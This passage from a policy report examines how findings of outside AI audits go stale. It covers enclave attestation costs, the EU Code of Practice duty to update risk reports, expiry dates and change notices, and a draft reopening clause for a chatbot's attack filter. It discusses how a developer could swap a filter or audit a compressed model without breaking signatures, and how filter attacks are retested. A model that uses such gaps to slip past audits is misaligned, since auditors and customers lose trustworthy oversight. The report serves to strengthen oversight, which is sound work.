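The customer no longer has to take the developer's word about which model is running, but the prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard tests on a small Llama model, with 500 prompts for each. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), and was about 110 times slower, mostly because the prototype could not use GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues think a version with suitable GPUs might cost only about five times as much as ordinary use, but GPU enclaves could not yet spread a large model over several GPUs.

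The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the GPU. The design lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed record linking the two. The audit could therefore understate what the full model can do, even though all the signatures would be genuine.

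Customers must also trust the hardware maker. If the chatbot's filter runs outside the enclave, the developer can replace it without invalidating any signature.

### The EU's duty to update

These methods can show that a system has changed, but they don't oblige anyone to respond. The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), does create such a duty for companies that sign it. For each model that poses systemic risks, a signatory gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

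- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, new tools or more computation.
- The way people use the model or build it into other systems has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
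- Other developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, such as a major improvement in testing methods.

If the company deliberately changes a model and puts the changed version on the market, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before the release. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so after becoming aware of the problem. The company must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. It may take up to 15 more business days if it immediately provides an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

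A company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed. If a new prompting method revealed a dangerous ability without changing the model, the company could skip the six-monthly update, but the general duty to update could still apply.

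The triggers are broad, but the company decides whether it has reasonable grounds to act on them. Wider use by the company's own staff could trigger an update, but the looser deadline would apply because the company is not putting a changed model on the market.

The Code also does little to keep an outside auditor's finding current. A new assessment would normally involve outside evaluators, but the company may reuse parts of its earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The company must include available outside reports in its own report, but the updating rules don't require it to mark old ones as out of date. In the filter example, an official at the AI Office might have to notice that the attached audit, from March, predates the new filter, from June.

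### Expiry dates, notices and monitoring

An auditor can also limit how long people rely on a finding by giving it an expiry date. Suppose each update to the chatbot independently has a 5% chance of materially changing the audit's result. The chance that the finding still holds after n updates is then 0.95ⁿ. If the developer updates the chatbot every two weeks, this chance falls as follows:

| Time since the audit | Updates | Chance that the finding still holds |
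|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2 | 90% |
| 20 weeks | 10 | 60% |
| 6 months | 13 | 51% |
| 1 year | 26 | 26% |

An expiry date is easy to understand and needs no cooperation from the developer. But with a six-month limit, about half of all findings would be wrong by the time they expired, and the rest would lapse while still right. For a finding to have a 90% chance of still being right when it expires, the limit would have to be four weeks. A typical evaluation takes about that long under the EU Code, so the auditor would have to start the next one as soon as it finished the last.

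Now suppose the developer notifies the auditor of every update, and a quick check catches 80% of material changes. Each update then has a 1% chance of causing a material change that nobody notices. Over ten updates, the chance of at least one such change is 10%, compared with 40% if nobody checks. If the developer reports only the updates it considers material, and recognises only half of the material ones, the chance rises to 26%. Reporting every update and letting the auditor decide which ones are material is therefore safer.

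Notices can also lead to unnecessary reopenings. If the quick check flags 10% of harmless updates, ten such updates will cause about one unnecessary reopening. And a developer can't give notice of something it doesn't know about, such as an undetected bug or a newly invented attack.

The 5% figure is invented, and real updates vary widely in risk. Their effects can also add up. If each of ten updates makes the filter miss 2 more attacks in 100, its failure rate rises from 2% to 22%, even though no single update looks alarming. The auditor should therefore compare each new version with the one it audited, not just with the previous one.

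Periodic audits cost more than expiry dates, but they replace the old finding with a new one. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the type of check to how quickly what it examines changes. They would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor API behaviour and settings continuously. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

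For a finding about the filter, the best combination is probably notice of every change, automated tests to catch unreported changes, and an expiry date in case both fail.

### A reopening clause

The table drafts a clause that an auditor and the chatbot's developer could add to their contract. The numbers are suggestions.

| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The auditor may reopen the finding if a change to the model, its instructions, filters, tools, computing limits or uses could materially alter the result. It may also do so after a serious incident, an unexplained alarm from monitoring, or credible evidence of a new attack. For the filter, a rise of 5 successful attacks in 100 since the audit is material. |
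| Notice | The developer tells the auditor about planned changes 10 business days in advance, and about unplanned ones within 2 business days of discovering them. Every month it sends a list of all changes, including those it considers minor. |
| Interim status | While the auditor investigates, both parties mark the finding "under review" wherever they publish or cite it, and state which version and dates it covers. |
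| Access | The developer keeps a working copy of the audited system, including its safeguards, for two years. The auditor can test the old and new versions and see the history of changes. |
| Deadline | The auditor confirms, amends or withdraws the finding within 20 business days. If it lacks the access to decide, the finding lapses. The finding also lapses after six months unless the auditor renews it. |
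| Publication | The auditor publishes its decision and reasons. The developer may redact specific secrets, but it cannot block the decision or a notice that the finding is under review or has lapsed. |

The trigger is the hardest part to write. People can dispute what a phrase like "material change" means, while a numerical threshold covers only the risk it measures and requires enough tests to detect a real change. If 2 of 100 attacks succeeded in March and 7 of 100 succeed in September, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 2% to 7% at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 270 attacks on each version.

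Developers could reasonably object to waiting 10 business days before fixing a dangerous weakness. The clause could let them make urgent fixes immediately if they notify the auditor the same day. They might also worry that "under review" sounds like an accusation. A standard explanation of the label would help, especially if the parties applied the label to all reviews, including routine ones.

With the preserved copy, the auditor can rerun the Polish attacks on the March system to learn whether the system has since deteriorated or the original finding understated the problem. Charnock and colleagues also recommend lasting access to replaced models so that others can repeat an evaluation. For new versions, they suggest that black-box access may be enough after a minor update, but that auditors should get deeper access after a large jump in capabilities. An auditor that relied on the developer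 to classify an update would still need to run a few quick tests of its own.

The clause also needs a consequence for failing to give notice. If the developer installs the cheaper filter in June and says nothing, the auditor should be able to declare that the finding lapsed on the day of the change. Customers who signed contracts after that day would know that the March audit did not cover the system they bought.
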